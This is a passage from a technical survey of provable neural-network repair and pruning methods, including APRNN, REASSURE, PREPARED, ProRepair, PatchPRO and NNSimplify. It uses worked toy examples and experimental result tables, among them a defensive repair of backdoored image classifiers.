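| Correct inputs broken, of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
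| Time | 21 s | stopped after 1 h 18 min |

The LP repair had zero drawdown and a generalisation of 94.69 per cent. Fine-tuning increased the number of errors even on its own sample of the slices, from 3 to 181. But the LP repair left 290 violations in the five-dimensional region, so a verifier run on the full property would still return a counterexample. The proof covers only ten flat slices, which have no volume in five dimensions, and so it applies to almost none of the situations that the property describes.

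### Keeping the ordinary architecture

A decoupled network has twice as many parameters as the original and needs software that can run both channels. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repair the ordinary network instead. Their tool, APRNN, adds constraints to the LP that keep active neurons active and inactive neurons inactive on every input under repair. The output is then linear in the weights of one layer. APRNN can also change the biases (the constants in the neurons' sums) in that layer and all later ones, because unknown biases are only added to the sums and never multiply other unknowns.

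Their example has one input and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, −x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 2)
h₃ = max(0, 0.5x)
y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5

The outputs at −1.5 and −0.5 are 0.25 and −0.25, and the repair must bring both to between −0.1 and 0.1. Only h₁ is active on these inputs. If w and b are its new weight and bias, and c is the new output bias, the constraints for x = −1.5 are

−1.5w + b ≥ 0
−0.1 ≤ 0.5(−1.5w + b) + c ≤ 0.1

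together with two inequalities that keep h₂ and h₃ inactive. The input −0.5 gives a similar set. The solver changes w from −1 to −0.4 and c from −0.5 to −0.2, which moves the outputs to 0.1 and −0.1. The sums entering h₁ are 0.6 and 0.2, so it is still active on both inputs, and the result is an ordinary network with the same neurons and connections.

However, the LP misses any repair in which a neuron has to switch on or off. In the toy network, (3, 4) leaves h₁ inactive and h₂ active, so y₁ − y₂ is −2h₂ and cannot be positive. If only the first-layer weights may change, APRNN's constraints rule out every repair with a margin of 0.1, although one of size 0.72 exists. Freeing the biases of both layers allows a repair of size 0.228. Tao and colleagues also report that the extra biases improve repairs in practice.

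To repair a region, APRNN imposes a single activation pattern at all its corners. Linear regions are convex, so the whole target region then lies inside one of them, and correct outputs at the corners again guarantee correct outputs throughout the region. APRNN does not need to compute the linear regions beforehand, which removes the restriction to two dimensions. But the network has to become linear on each target region, which can make the repair larger than necessary.

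In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, if one activation pattern must hold throughout the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the smallest repair under the sum norm is to raise the constant in h₂ by 0.5, which keeps both neurons active and flattens the output to −0.5. If the user first splits the interval at x = 1 and allows a different pattern on each side, the change of −0.2 is enough. Splitting a target region where the original network bends can therefore allow a smaller repair.

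The number of corners is another limit. A box with five inputs has 32, which is manageable, but a box around an image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴. PREPARED, a later tool from the same group, uses bounds on the outputs instead.

APRNN runs in polynomial time and handles activation functions that are only partly linear. Hardswish, for example, is zero below −3, equal to its input above 3, and curved in between, so the constraints can keep a neuron's input in one of the two linear ranges. Tao and colleagues repaired large image classifiers, including one with 152 layers, and report better speed, scalability and generalisation than decoupled networks or Fu and Li's patches.

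### Adding a patch to one linear region

Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, produced the patch networks that removed the watermarks from a digit classifier. It starts from a single faulty input. Each neuron's state on that input gives one linear inequality, and together these inequalities describe the linear region that contains the input.

Take a network adapted from their example, with two inputs between 0 and 1:

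y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

The property is y ≤ 2. It fails only where both neurons are active, and the output there is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). An LP finds a linear correction p(x) that restores the property on this region with the smallest possible maximum of |p|. Here it can return p(x) = −(x₁ + x₂)/2. This lowers the output at (1, 1) to exactly 2, and no correction with a smaller maximum of |p| would restore the property.

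Added everywhere, p would change outputs that were already acceptable. REASSURE therefore builds a support function g, which is 1 on the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it. If K is the largest value of |p| over all inputs, the patch is

max(0, p + Kg − K) − max(0, −p + Kg − K)

This equals p where g = 1, fades out as g falls, and is zero where g = 0 because both terms are zero there. The input (0.45, 0.95) lies just outside the region because 2x₁ − x₂ is −0.05. If g reaches zero where 2x₁ − x₂ = −0.1, then g is 0.5 at this input, and the patch changes the output by −0.2 rather than the full −0.7. The fading keeps the network continuous, and since the patch consists of ReLU neurons, the repaired network is still an ordinary ReLU network.

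Fu and Li prove that a patch always exists. On a single linear region, a linear correction can turn the output into any constant, including an acceptable one. They also prove that if g falls steeply enough, the patch doesn't change regions that don't touch the repaired one and never makes a correct neighbour incorrect. But they give no formula for how steeply g must fall, so a careful user would verify the patched network.

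Fu and Li's main test of region repair used a simplified collision avoidance network with three inputs. The network should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, but it violated this property on 87 linear regions. Fu and Li compared their patches with a decoupled network repaired in its first hidden layer. To measure damage, they counted how many of 79 correct regions in the mirror-image situation became incorrect.

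| Regions repaired | Accuracy, patches | Damaged, patches | Accuracy, decoupled | Damaged, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 0% | 89.6% | 4% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 0% | 83.1% | 8% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 0% | 83.8% | 8% |
| 87 | 97.8% | 0% | 85.6% | 0% |

Patching all 87 regions took 2.5 seconds, while the decoupled repair took 26 seconds, nearly all of it spent listing corners. REASSURE avoids this step by rewriting its LP in an equivalent form that uses the region's inequalities directly, so it also works on images.

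Such a local method generalises poorly. Fu and Li corrected misclassified test images for a digit classifier with 98.0 per cent accuracy. Correcting 10, 20, 50 and 100 images raised the accuracy to 98.1, 98.2, 98.5 and 99.0 per cent. The test set has 10,000 images, so the corrected images alone account for these gains. The patches did no visible harm, but they apparently didn't fix any other images.

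Patches also make the network larger. In the collision avoidance test, each patch added an average of 66 parameters to a network of about 3,000. With up to about 45 patches, the patched network is smaller than a decoupled network, which always has twice as many parameters as the original. All 87 patches add about 5,700 parameters and nearly triple the network's size.

The overhead is far larger for images, because each patch needs weights for every input and every inequality. Fu and Li therefore attach the patch to a late hidden layer. On an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, this added 500,000 parameters per region, a thousandth of what a patch on the input layer would need. After 50 corrections, accuracy fell from 83.1 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for a decoupled repair. A patch on a hidden layer is local only with respect to that layer's values, so it can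 also affect images that look quite different but produce similar values there.

### Constraining gradients

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) applies APRNN's technique to gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Some safety rules limit this rate, and some methods for explaining a model's answers use it to estimate how much each part of the input mattered.

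While the activation pattern stays fixed, the gradient of a ReLU network is a product of weights, so it is linear in the weights of any one layer. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, the gradient at x = 1.5 is b − a. An LP can therefore limit this gradient directly, with added constraints that keep both neurons active at that input. Tao and Thakur's tool, ProGrad, solves such LPs for a list of inputs. It can edit only the last few layers, so the size of the LP depends on those layers instead of the whole model.

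This makes it possible to edit language models. Tao and Thakur edited two small ones, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using sentences from film reviews whose sentiment the models had misjudged. A larger model from the same family had judged each sentence correctly. They wanted the small model's attributions, the estimated importance of each word or part of a word, to match the larger model's. They computed attributions with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual sentence.

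The table shows the results for 100 sentences per model. Accuracy refers to separate validation sentences with two possible labels.

| Model and method | Attribution constraints met | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 25.5% | 60.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 52.7% | 49.1% |
| Llama, ProGrad | 100% | 60.7% |
| Qwen, original | 26.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 29.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen, ProGrad | 100% | 88.2% |

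ProGrad took 9 minutes for Llama and 28 for Qwen. The accuracy comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning, because Tao and Thakur reported the settings that met the most attribution constraints, and other settings may have been more accurate.

For each listed sentence, ProGrad rescales the attributions to run from 0 to 1, and guarantees only that each of the small model's attributions is within 0.05 of the larger model's. With 200 sentences, the tolerance was 0.1. The attributions are approximations computed at 25 points along the path. The constraints don't restrict which label the model gives, even on the listed sentences, and they don't cover any other sentence. Matching attributions also don't prove that the small model reaches its answer in the same way as the large one. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use the tool to tamper with a model's explanations.

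In an image experiment, ProGrad made a classifier's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that influence its answer, match a reference on all of 1,000 noisy images. On 4,000 similar images with other levels of noise, the share of constraints met rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, even with a looser tolerance. Overall accuracy fell from 78.3 to 77.4 per cent.

The same limit applies to safety rules. Tao and Thakur trained a small network to imitate a function whose gradient at x must lie between −x and x. After ordinary training, the gradient was outside this range at 4.3 per cent of the sampled points. ProGrad removed all these violations in 10 seconds and made the network more accurate, but it did not prove that the gradient stays within the range between the sampled points.

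In all these experiments, ProGrad edited only the last layer. No activation function follows that layer, so the LP needed no constraints to stop neurons from switching. The experiments show that the method can handle large models, but not how many repairs those constraints would rule out in earlier layers.

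## Repair using bounds on the network's outputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method needs a list of linear regions and APRNN needs a list of corners, and both lists become too long for input regions with many dimensions. A repair method can avoid these lists by computing guaranteed bounds on the outputs over the whole input region, as a verifier does, and changing the weights until the bounds satisfy the property. If the lower bound on an output is above the required minimum, then the output is above it for every input in the region.

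A network can satisfy a property even when its bounds don't, because the bounds are usually wider than the range of outputs the network produces. A method that relies on bounds will miss a repair that results in such a network, or make a larger change than it needs to.

### What the bounds lose on one neuron

Take a network with one hidden neuron and an input x between −1 and 1:

h = max(0, x + b)
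y = h + d

Both constants start at 0, and the property is y ≥ 0.5, which fails for every x below 0.5. Since h is never negative, raising d to 0.5 is enough to repair the network.

An LP has to use a lower limit on h to find this repair. The sum x + b is at least b − 1, so a number is a valid lower limit if it is at most 0 or at most b − 1. An LP can't express this "or". *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) therefore fixes a slope c between 0 and 1 in advance and uses c(b − 1) as the lower limit. Any such c gives a valid limit, but the size of the repair depends on c. The table gives this size in the sum norm.

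| Slope c | Repair found if b and d may change | Repair found if only b may change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With c = 0, the lower limit on h is zero whatever b is, so raising b doesn't help in the LP, and the LP misses the repair in the last column. With c = 1, the LP allows h to fall to −1, although a ReLU output can't be negative, and the first repair is three times as large as necessary.

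### PREPARED, step by step

Tao and Thakur's tool, PREPARED, writes the limits on each layer as linear constraints on the new weights and solves a single LP. The user first chooses how many of the last layers may change. An ordinary verification tool computes limits on the values entering the first of these layers. Since the earlier weights don't change, these limits are constants.

In the first layer that may change, each unknown weight w multiplies a value x with known limits. If x lies between 1 and 3, the largest possible value of wx is 3w when w is positive and w when w is negative. The LP introduces a variable v and requires both v ≥ w and v ≥ 3w, so v is a valid upper limit whatever the sign of w. The lower limit works the same way with the inequalities reversed.

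If a ReLU comes next, the upper limit on its output must be at least v and at least 0. An LP can express both conditions exactly, so only the lower limits need the slope c. For example, if h = max(0, wx) with w = 2 and the property is h ≤ 4, the LP lowers w to 4/3, and no smaller change would work.

In later layers, where the limits on the incoming values are unknown, PREPARED changes only the biases, as APRNN does. Finally, the LP requires the limits on the outputs to satisfy the property and minimises the size of the change. This method runs in polynomial time, handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, and keeps the architecture unchanged. Several properties can share one LP. If a property allows a choice, such as either of two advisories, PREPARED uses a mixed-integer program (an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers), which can take exponential time to solve.

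Bounding each output separately can rule out further valid repairs. Suppose y₁ = h + 1 and y₂ = h, where h runs from 0 to 5, so y₁ is always larger by 1. The separate bounds are 1 to 6 for y₁ and 0 to 5 for y₂, and because they overlap, they don't establish that y₁ ≥ y₂. If only the constant terms (1 and 0) could change, the LP would widen the gap between them from 1 to 5, although no change is needed.

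### PREPARED on competition benchmarks, images and text

No efficient tool existed for this task, so Tao and Thakur built baselines for comparison. Each baseline combines a verifier with a method that proves nothing by itself, running the two in a counterexample-guided loop. One uses DL2, which trains with a penalty for violated constraints, and another uses APRNN on individual counterexamples.

The first test used networks and properties from 12 of the 15 benchmarks in the 2022 verification competition.

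| Task | Problems | Time limit | PREPARED | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one violated property | 423 | 10 min | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| Satisfy all of a network's properties | 66 | 1 h | 62 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED needed at most 45 seconds for a single property and usually less than 10. The competitors scored low partly because of the time limit. On ACAS Xu, DL2 repaired none of the 47 single violations in ten minutes, but with an hour per network it satisfied all properties on 38 of 42 networks.

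More seriously, the competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so nobody knows how much damage these repairs did. Each weight could change by up to 10, which is enough to ruin a network, and a ruined network still counts as a success if it satisfies the property.

The image experiment did measure the damage. Tao and Thakur took a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and one for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each classifier they chose 50 foggy images that it misclassified. The repaired network had to correctly label each image and every version of it in which each colour value changed by at most half a brightness level out of 255 for CIFAR-10, or one level for Tiny ImageNet. SABR and STAPS are certified training methods, which train a network on bounds.

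| Method | CIFAR-10: proved, of 50 | Accuracy | Time | Tiny ImageNet: proved, of 50 | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 79.2% | | 0 | 28.9% | |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.3% | 88 s | 50 | 28.2% | 663 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 | 73.6% | 4,780 s | 47 | 22.8% | stopped after 4 h |
| SABR with verifier | 50 | 57.1% | 38 s | 50 | 20.2% | 230 s |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 | 57.4% | 15 s | 50 | 20.8% | 112 s |
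| APRNN | 5 | 79.0% | 20 s | 12 | 28.8% | 417 s |

Among the methods that repaired all 50 images, PREPARED kept the most accuracy, but it generalised less well than SABR. On 200 versions of the Tiny ImageNet images with other amounts of fog, PREPARED classified 149 correctly, compared with 192 for SABR. The best PREPARED repairs changed only the last layer, which has no ReLU after it, so the slope c had no effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the relaxation worsens the repair when earlier layers change.

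For text, Tao and Thakur repaired a 12-layer version of the language model BERT that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The network had to keep the correct label when the numbers representing a sentence changed slightly. Before the repair, the verifier could prove this for 60 of 66 sentences. PREPARED raised the total to 66 in about 16 minutes, and accuracy fell from 84.1 to 83.5 per cent. APRNN raised the total to 61, and DL2 lowered it to 52. The verifier is incomplete, so the network may also meet the requirement for some of the sentences where the verifier couldn't prove it.

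PREPARED can also serve as the last step of training. Tao and Thakur trained a network to simulate the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, then edited it so that it conserved mass on every weighted average of the training inputs. On test data, the violation of mass conservation fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², the same as in the reference simulation. The network's relative error rose from 0.26 to 0.50 per cent.

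### Moving the features instead of the decision

PREPARED and APRNN usually change the last few layers, and Ma and colleagues argue that this causes the loss of accuracy. The early layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of features, and the last layers use these features to choose a label. Changing the last layers can therefore change the labels of ordinary images too. Ma and colleagues' tool, ProRepair, adjusts only the early layers, so that the faulty input produces features that the last layers already label correctly.

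The target is the preimage of the correct label in feature space. Computing all of it would take too long, so ProRepair looks for one small box inside it, called a proxy box. It starts with a box around the current features and computes linear bounds on the outputs over this box. If the bounds don't prove the correct label for the whole box, ProRepair moves the centre to the point in the box where the bounds are most favourable and tries again.

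The toy network with two inputs shows the steps. Its features are h₁ and h₂, and its last layer gives y₁ − y₂ = 2(h₁ − h₂). The input (3, 4) has features (0, 2) and needs label 1. With a box that extends 0.5 in each direction, the search goes as follows:

| Centre of the box | Lowest value of y₁ − y₂ in the box |
|---|---|
| (0, 2) | −6 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | −4 |
| (1, 1) | −2 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The last box is safe if a tie counts as correct. ProRepair then trains the first layer to move the features of (3, 4) towards the centre of this box, (1.5, 0.5). Getting within 0.5 of the centre is enough. ProRepair aims for the centre rather than the edge because the distance to the edge shrinks to zero as the features approach it, so training could stall just outside the box. Unlike PREPARED, ProRepair doesn't look for the smallest weight change.

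Proving a point repair correct only requires running the network on the listed inputs. Ma and colleagues tested how such repairs affect other inputs when a network has a backdoor, meaning that an attacker has trained it to give a chosen label whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. They repaired 50 triggered images at a time. The table shows the results for a traffic sign classifier with a trigger blended into the whole image. SEAM, which makes a network unlearn the backdoor, and I-REPAIR, which fine-tunes selected parameters, also received 1 per cent of the clean training data.

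| Method | Listed images correct | Accuracy on clean images | New triggered images correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98.5% | 1.2% | |
| ProRepair | 100% | 97.2% | 89.8% | 1.3 s |
| Decoupled network | 100% | 62.0% | 9.8% | 5 h 18 min |
| APRNN | 100% | 58.5% | 6.6% | 23 min |
| SEAM | 94% | 77.8% | 59.2% | 1.9 s |
| I-REPAIR | 20% | 93.0% | 7.2% | 4.1 s |

On average across 24 combinations of network, data set and trigger, ProRepair lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy and correctly classified 73 per cent of new triggered images. Its results were weakest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Networks repaired on that data set still misclassified about 70 per cent of new images with the blended trigger. APRNN sometimes kept more accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 case, its repaired network had 92.9 per cent accuracy and ProRepair's had 90.5 per cent, but APRNN corrected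 only 30 per cent of new triggered images, while ProRepair corrected 90 per cent.

ProRepair also generalised well on foggy digits. After Ma and colleagues used it to repair a network on 100 of them, accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 23 to 82 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for APRNN and 30 per cent for a decoupled network.

### Splitting a region until the bounds hold

To repair a network over a whole region, ProRepair computes linear bounds over the region and uses them to estimate which input violates the property most. If this input is a real counterexample, the tool repairs the network for that single input. It then computes the bounds again and cuts every unproved region in half, because bounds are tighter on smaller regions. It returns a network only when it has proved the property on every piece, and stops without a result if there are more than 10,000 pieces.

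To choose which input's range to cut, ProRepair multiplies the width of each range by the input's estimated influence on the violated constraints and picks the input with the highest score. On ACAS Xu, this took 150 steps on average, while cutting the widest range took 358 and left two networks unrepaired.

Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair with APRNN on regions in which a limited number of input values could vary. With 16 varying pixels in a digit image, APRNN repaired 18 of 20 cases, but it took more than three hours on average and its repairs lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. ProRepair repaired all 20 in under a second each. On CIFAR-10, APRNN failed in every case with 10 varying values, while ProRepair repaired 48 of 50 cases with 120 varying values and 41 of 50 with 160. ProRepair also repaired 49 of 50 digit images in which all 784 pixels could vary, but only by a thousandth of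 the brightness range. Most failures in larger regions occur because the verifier's bounds become too loose to prove the property, even after many cuts.

For the second ACAS Xu property, ProRepair succeeded on all 36 networks tested, in 1 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN repaired 8. Earlier studies found violations in only 34 networks, so two of the 36 may not have needed a repair. ProRepair occasionally called a complete verifier to prove the harder cases. Ma and colleagues didn't measure how the repairs affected other advisories, because the original training and test data are not public. Boetius and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each repaired network with its original. Without a similar test, ProRepair's speed on ACAS Xu is little evidence of the quality of its repairs.

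### Patches trained on bounds

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* describes PatchPRO, which first appeared in 2024 as ADVREPAIR. PatchPRO leaves the original network untouched and trains a small patch network for the neighbourhood of each listed input. A component called the indicator checks whether a new input lies in one of these neighbourhoods. If it does, PatchPRO adds the matching patch's output to the original network's output.

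PatchPRO trains each patch on bounds instead of sampled inputs. For each wrong label, it computes an upper limit on how far that label's score can exceed the correct label's score anywhere in the neighbourhood. The training loss is the sum of the positive limits, so limits of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.4. A loss of zero proves that no input in the neighbourhood gets a wrong label. If training doesn't reach zero, PatchPRO cuts the neighbourhood into smaller boxes and continues. It trains each patch separately, so someone would have to verify the sum of two patches wherever their neighbourhoods overlap.

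This kind of repair is easy because all the inputs in a neighbourhood should get the same label, and a patch can ensure this by adding a large constant to that label's score. On three networks that classify digits, PatchPRO repaired up to 1,000 neighbourhoods at a time without any loss of accuracy. Decoupled networks also corrected the listed inputs, but lost up to 77 points of accuracy.

An input outside all the neighbourhoods has no patch of its own. PatchPRO runs the original network on it and adds up every patch made for the label the network predicts. If the prediction is wrong, these patches can reinforce the mistake.

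In the tests, PatchPRO chose patches using the clean image and kept them while an attacker altered it. On CIFAR-10, the two patched networks resisted attacks on 93.4 and 88.3 per cent of test images, while the best competitor, an adversarial training method, did so on less than 7 per cent. The patched networks' scores exactly match the original networks' accuracies on clean images, as one would expect if the patches simply preserved the label each image had before the attack. In practice, a classifier may receive only the altered image, and PatchPRO would then choose patches using a prediction the attacker has already changed. The developers suggest using a separate method to detect such images and recover their correct labels, so the defence depends on how well that method works.

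The CIFAR-10 repairs are also not proven. Bounds on a large network are slow to compute and too loose, so PatchPRO starts from the features near the end of the network. It estimates the range of these features from sampled attacks, which may miss some of the features that inputs in the neighbourhood can produce.

The proof does hold on ACAS Xu. PatchPRO repaired all 35 networks tested, in 21 seconds on average. It changed none of the advisories in a test set of 5,000 inputs, while decoupled networks changed 89 per cent of them. The patch was as large as the original network, so each repair doubled the network's size.

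### Choosing neurons and repairing unfairness

Bounds can also guide a repair without proving that it works. In the toy network, suppose again that (3, 4) should get label 1. Lowering h₂ from 2 to 0 only produces a tie, whereas raising h₁ above 2 makes label 1 win. Bounding the outputs as a given neuron varies shows which neurons are worth changing. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) used verification results to find the neurons most responsible for a violation, measuring each neuron's contribution by the gradient of the output. VeRe, a 2024 tool by Ma and others, uses linear relaxation to estimate how much each neuron could contribute to a repair, then optimises the parameters of the most promising ones. According to Ma and colleagues, this locates faults more precisely than earlier statistical methods when data is scarce. But VeRe needs some clean data, can't repair whole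 regions and gives no guarantee.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* presents ProF, a tool that uses bounds to repair violations of individual fairness. Individual fairness requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, get the same decision. ProF starts from a person whom the network treats unfairly and considers all the versions of that person with other values of the sensitive attributes. It bounds the network's output over this set and looks for weights that give every version the same decision.

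The network is consistent if it either approves every version of the person or rejects every version. Because either outcome is allowed, ProF solves a mixed-integer program to find the new weights. In tests on four standard data sets, the repairs generalised to up to 95.9 per cent of the full data and up to 93.2 per cent of the entire input space, but the proof covers only the sets around the listed people.

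### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs covered | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | the property holds | whole target region | unchanged |
| ProRepair | the property holds | listed inputs or whole boxes | unchanged |
| PatchPRO, small networks | the property holds | listed neighbourhoods or boxes | adds patches and an indicator |
| PatchPRO, large networks | none | | adds patches and an indicator |
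| VeRe | none | | unchanged |
| ProF | same decision for all versions of a person | sets around listed people | unchanged |

When any of these methods fails, a repair may still exist. PREPARED's LP may have no solution because its bounds are too loose, and ProRepair and PatchPRO can also fail because training gets stuck. PREPARED finishes after solving one LP, and if it fails, the user can try other slopes or allow more layers to change. PatchPRO is the natural choice if ordinary behaviour must not change at all and a larger network is acceptable.

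### Certified training

Certified training uses the same kind of bounds while the network is first learning its task. For each training image, it computes bounds on the outputs over a small box around the image, then trains the network as if the worst outputs within these bounds were the real ones. The network learns both to classify images correctly and to keep its bounds tight. SABR computes the bounds over a smaller box inside the required one, so the network loses less accuracy, but the bounds no longer cover every alteration in the required box.

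Certified training improves average performance over the training set but doesn't guarantee any particular property, so a verifier then checks each image separately. The CIFAR-10 network that Tao and Thakur repaired was trained with SABR. It classified 79.2 per cent of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 75.8 per cent. For Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 28.9 and 20.5 per cent. Two conventionally trained networks in the PatchPRO tests reached 64 and 68 per cent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but they had different architectures, so certified training may not explain the whole difference.

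Certified training is a fast repair method but does more damage, as the fall from 79 to 57 per cent on CIFAR-10 shows. It spreads the correction over many weights, and the 50 images it learns from do little to preserve the rest of the network's behaviour. The damage can be smaller when the network and its inputs are small. ART trains a whole network on bounds for a given property, splitting the region as it goes. In the PatchPRO tests, it repaired all 35 ACAS Xu networks and changed 5 per cent of advisories.

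The two approaches can also work together. PREPARED needs tight bounds on the values entering the layers it changes, and SABR had already trained both image networks to have tight bounds. A network of the same size with ordinary training would probably have been harder to repair with PREPARED.

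## Removing neurons that provably do not matter

A verifier can also help shrink a network without changing what it does. The usual method, pruning, deletes the connections with the smallest weights and then retrains the network to recover the lost accuracy. Pruning doesn't guarantee that the smaller network behaves like the original, and it can overlook neurons that contribute nothing.

Gokulanathan and colleagues give an example in which two neurons, v₂ and v₃, always have the same value, and a third computes v₄ = v₂ − v₃. Since v₄ is zero for every input, it never affects the later layers. Pruning by weight size can't identify v₄, because all the weights have the same size. Bounding v₂ and v₃ separately doesn't show that v₄ is always zero either, but a complete verifier can prove it. Once v₄ is removed, v₂ and v₃ can be removed too, because nothing else uses them.

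### Finding neurons that are always zero

NNSimplify, the tool that Gokulanathan and colleagues built, has three steps:

1. Run the network on many random inputs, and rule out every hidden neuron that takes a non-zero value on any of them.
2. For each remaining candidate, run a query for an input that gives it a non-zero value. Go through the network layer by layer, and leave the layers after the candidate out of the query, since they can't affect it.
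3. Delete every neuron for which the verifier reports UNSAT, together with its connections. Then delete any neuron that has lost all its outgoing connections.

The random inputs save time, because one input is enough to rule a neuron out, while proving it useless takes a full verification query.

Gokulanathan and colleagues ran 20,000 random inputs through each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which left 1,069 of the 13,500 hidden neurons as candidates for removal. With a four-hour limit per query, the verifier proved that 535 were removable, refuted 15 and timed out on 519. On average, each network lost 4 per cent of its neurons. Most lost between 11 and 15 of their 300, and the most any network lost was 29, or about 10 per cent. The 15 refuted candidates had looked useless on all 20,000 random inputs, so sampling alone would have led to their removal by mistake.

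The timeouts alone used about 2,000 hours of computing. A faster verifier could resolve many of them, but even if all 519 neurons were removable, the average would rise to only 7.8 per cent.

The proof also has a small gap. Marabou, the verifier Gokulanathan and colleagues used, can't express the condition that a value is nonzero, so they searched for values of at least 0.01. An UNSAT answer therefore doesn't rule out positive values below 0.01, which later weights could amplify. They tried several thresholds on one network and removed almost the same neurons each time, so the neurons probably were at zero. A stricter query would check whether the sum entering the ReLU can reach zero. If it can't, the sum is always negative and the neuron's value is exactly zero. But this query would miss v₄, whose sum is always exactly zero.

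### Merging a neuron into the next layer

A neuron that is always active also does less than it seems to. It passes on its sum unchanged, so the next layer could compute that sum itself. Suppose a neuron v has become linear, and a neuron u in the next layer uses its value:

v = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …
u = b′ + c·v + other terms

Lahav and Katz substitute the first equation into the second:

u = (b′ + c·b) + c·c₁x₁ + c·c₂x₂ + … + other terms

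For example, if v = 2x + 1 and the sum entering u is 3v + y − 2, that sum becomes 6x + y + 1. After the same substitution in every neuron that uses v, nothing depends on v, so v can be removed. The substitution is exact and requires no retraining. The difficult part is deciding when a straight line can replace a ReLU.

### Four kinds of redundancy

Lahav and Katz define four conditions under which this replacement is acceptable. In the queries below, UNSAT means that the neuron is redundant.

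| Kind | Condition | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | the neuron is always inactive, or always active | an input that makes its sum positive, or one that makes it negative |
| Forward | a line can replace the ReLU without changing the final outputs | an input on which the outputs of the old and new networks differ |
| Relaxed | a line stays within a chosen error of the ReLU | none, since bounds on the neuron's sum are enough |
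| Result-preserving | a line can replace the ReLU without changing any label | an input to which the old and new networks give different labels |

Phase redundancy includes the neurons that NNSimplify removes and adds those that are always active.

Forward redundancy covers neurons that switch on and off but whose effect later cancels out. For example, a neuron might compute y = max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, and feed two neurons that compute max(0, y + 1) and max(0, y + 2). If the output is the second minus the first, it is always 1. Replacing y with zero can change the values of both neurons but not the output.

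In Lahav and Katz's example of a result-preserving neuron, the network gives label 1 to inputs above 0.1 and label 2 to inputs below it. One neuron is active only above 0.2, where it raises the score of label 1 and lowers that of label 2. For the input 0.5, labels 1 and 2 score 1.3 and 0.3 with the neuron and 1.0 and 0.6 without it, so the network gives label 1 either way. The result-preserving condition can also exempt inputs on which the original network's top two scores were very close.

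Some queries take more computation than others. A phase query can leave out the later layers and the other neurons in the same layer. The forward and result-preserving queries need a second copy of everything from the neuron onwards, so the verifier can compare the two versions. Lahav and Katz therefore begin with mixed-integer programs that bound each neuron's sum, stopping each program after about ten seconds. They then use random inputs to rule out more candidates, and the verifier checks only the remaining ones.

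Phase-redundant neurons can all be removed at once, because removing them changes no other value in the network. Removing several result-preserving neurons together can change the label, even if each could be removed safely on its own. For example, if label 1 leads by 1 point and two neurons each contribute 0.6 points to that lead, removing either one keeps the label, but removing both changes it. Lahav and Katz first use random inputs to assemble a set that seems safe to remove, then verify the removal of the whole set with a single query.

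### Replacing a ReLU with its best line

For relaxed redundancy, suppose that a neuron's sum x lies between a lower bound lb < 0 and an upper bound ub > 0. Lahav and Katz show that the line with the smallest maximum error is

ub·x / (ub − lb) + e, where e = −lb·ub / (2(ub − lb))

and that e is also its maximum error. The line is too low by e at both ends of the range and too high by e at zero, where the ReLU bends. Any shift or tilt would make one of these three errors larger.

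For sums between −1 and 1, the error is 0.25, as in the earlier example of the line z/2 + 1/4. When nearly all of the range is on one side of zero, the ReLU is almost a straight line and the error is much smaller.

| Range of the sum | Error if replaced by 0 | Error if replaced by x | Error of the best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| −0.1 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

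When several neurons are replaced by lines, their errors add rather than multiply, but the weights between layers scale them. Suppose the neurons in the first two rows feed one output with weights 2 and −3. The output can then be wrong by at most 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.045, or about 0.64. Passing that output to another layer through a weight of 10 would raise the limit to about 6.4. Lahav and Katz carry these limits through the network and can stop removing neurons when the limit on the final outputs reaches a chosen tolerance.

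They applied this to all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each row of the table includes the neurons removed in the first two rows. The last three rows are alternatives that allow different errors per neuron.

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Limit on output error |
|---|---|---|
| always inactive | 4.0% | 0 |
| also always active | 4.2% | 0 |
| also relaxed, error up to 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
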